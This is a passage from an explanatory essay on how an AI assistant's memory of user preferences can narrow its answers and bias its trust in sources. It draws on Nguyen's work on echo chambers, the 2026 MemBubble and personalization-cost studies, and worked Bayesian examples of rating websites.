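Nguyen also describes how agreement can seem like stronger evidence than it is. Someone who thinks the Paleo diet is best might choose to trust people because they agree. Their recommendations are then almost no evidence for the diet, even if each of them reached that view independently. Nguyen warns that people easily forget to allow for this, because time and the interface hide how they chose whom to trust. A stored memory that labels a site "trusted" without recording why would make that choice even harder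 to see.

To undo this kind of distrust, an assistant would have to discard a site's old score and judge the site again on evidence that both sides accept, such as whether its drug doses match official labels. If the accurate site from the earlier example got three doses right, its chance of being good would rise only from 4% to 21%. If the assistant started again from 50%, the same three doses would raise it to 85%. Nguyen similarly thinks that people may have to rebuild their beliefs from the beginning to escape an echo chamber.

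### Do remembered preferences narrow the answers?

Research on current assistants provides more evidence about bubbles than about echo chambers. Hagar's experiment found that a stored preference for a publisher made models cite that publisher more prominently. Two other studies from 2026 measured the variety of answers rather than the variety of sources.

*MemBubble* uses 1,000 open-ended questions and preferences from real conversations with chatbots. Each question shares a general topic with a stored preference but concerns a different situation, so the preference might be relevant without determining the answer. In the paper's example, a user who once complained about immigration asks for local news, and the assistant keeps suggesting negative stories about foreigners.

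The researchers had six models answer every question ten times, and another model grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. Without memory, all ten answers fell into one group for about 6% of questions. With the five memory systems tested, this happened for about 34% of questions. Entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread across groups, fell by an average of 34.1%. The drop was 46.7% with Mem0 and 21.8% with MemoryOS, which had the smallest effect.

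Giving the models the complete conversation history barely changed the average variety of their answers. This suggests that the narrowing comes largely from how memory systems select and condense information, not just from access to a user's past. A preference may have less influence among the unrelated remarks of a long history than in a short memory placed right next to the question.

Less variety can be helpful, as when an assistant leaves out restaurants that serve nothing a vegan can eat. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tried to separate helpful narrowing from harmful narrowing. They combined 50 user profiles with 100 requests for advice and sampled each personalized response 20 times. For each user, they identified which of roughly 20 possible recommendations would be useful, to see whether personalization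 left out good options as well as bad ones.

Across 13 models, adding profiles and retrieved memories made preference narrowing 41.7% worse on average. The memories were synthetic, and the researchers chose to include conversations close to the subject of each question, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Neither study let new memories build on the narrowed answers. The studies show that memory can restrict what a user sees, but not that the restriction grows over time or leads to distrust of other sources.

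### When plausibility is a fair test

It is often sensible to judge a source by its claims. If an unknown site says that the Earth is flat, a reader who is virtually certain that it isn't should lower their estimate of the chance that the site is good from 50% to about 17%. It would be foolish to ignore this when the same site gives medical advice. An assistant that ignored absurd claims would have to trust a site full of them as much as any other unknown site.

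The method depends on the user not being too overconfident. If a user is 90% sure of each of many claims, each agreement with a site multiplies the odds that the site is good by 1.64, and each disagreement multiplies them by 0.36, so one disagreement cancels about two agreements. In the long run, a good site gains trust only if the user is right about more than 72% of those claims. A user who is right about 70% of them will slowly learn to distrust good sites.

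Even accurate background knowledge may not help much. When Merdes and colleagues told their simulated agents how often claims of this kind were true, the agents estimated the source's reliability better, especially when nearly all or nearly none of the claims were true. But in those cases the agents already had a good idea of the answer. Their beliefs about the claim became only modestly more accurate, and with very reliable sources they sometimes did worse than agents with fixed trust, because they gave the reports almost no weight.

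The user's belief also has to come from somewhere other than the source it is used to test. If the user learned about the supplement from the health site, the site's later agreement shows only that it still makes the same claim. A site that tailors its articles to its readers' opinions will also keep gaining trust, however often those readers are wrong. An assistant with good records of where the user's beliefs came from could notice the first problem, but the second is much harder to detect.

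Finally, the assistant must be able to reverse its judgment of a source. In the original example, the chance that a site was good fell to 26% after it denied the claim about the supplement. If a trial later shows that the site was right, that chance should rise to 64%, because the site has now given one correct answer. An assistant that stored only the 26% couldn't work this out. Merdes and colleagues describe the problem more generally. An agent that updates its belief and its trust after each report, then treats them as unrelated, will weigh later evidence wrongly and reach different conclusions depending on the order of the reports. To avoid this, the agent would have to keep all the reports and recalculate from the beginning. They consider that unrealistic for most agents, but it is much easier for software that keeps its records.

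If a page makes an implausible claim, an assistant could therefore trust it less during the current conversation without saving the lower score. For the migraine site, it would save "denied that the supplement works; the user believed otherwise; unchecked". But it can record an error for the flat-Earth site, because strong evidence independent of the user already shows that the site's claim is false.
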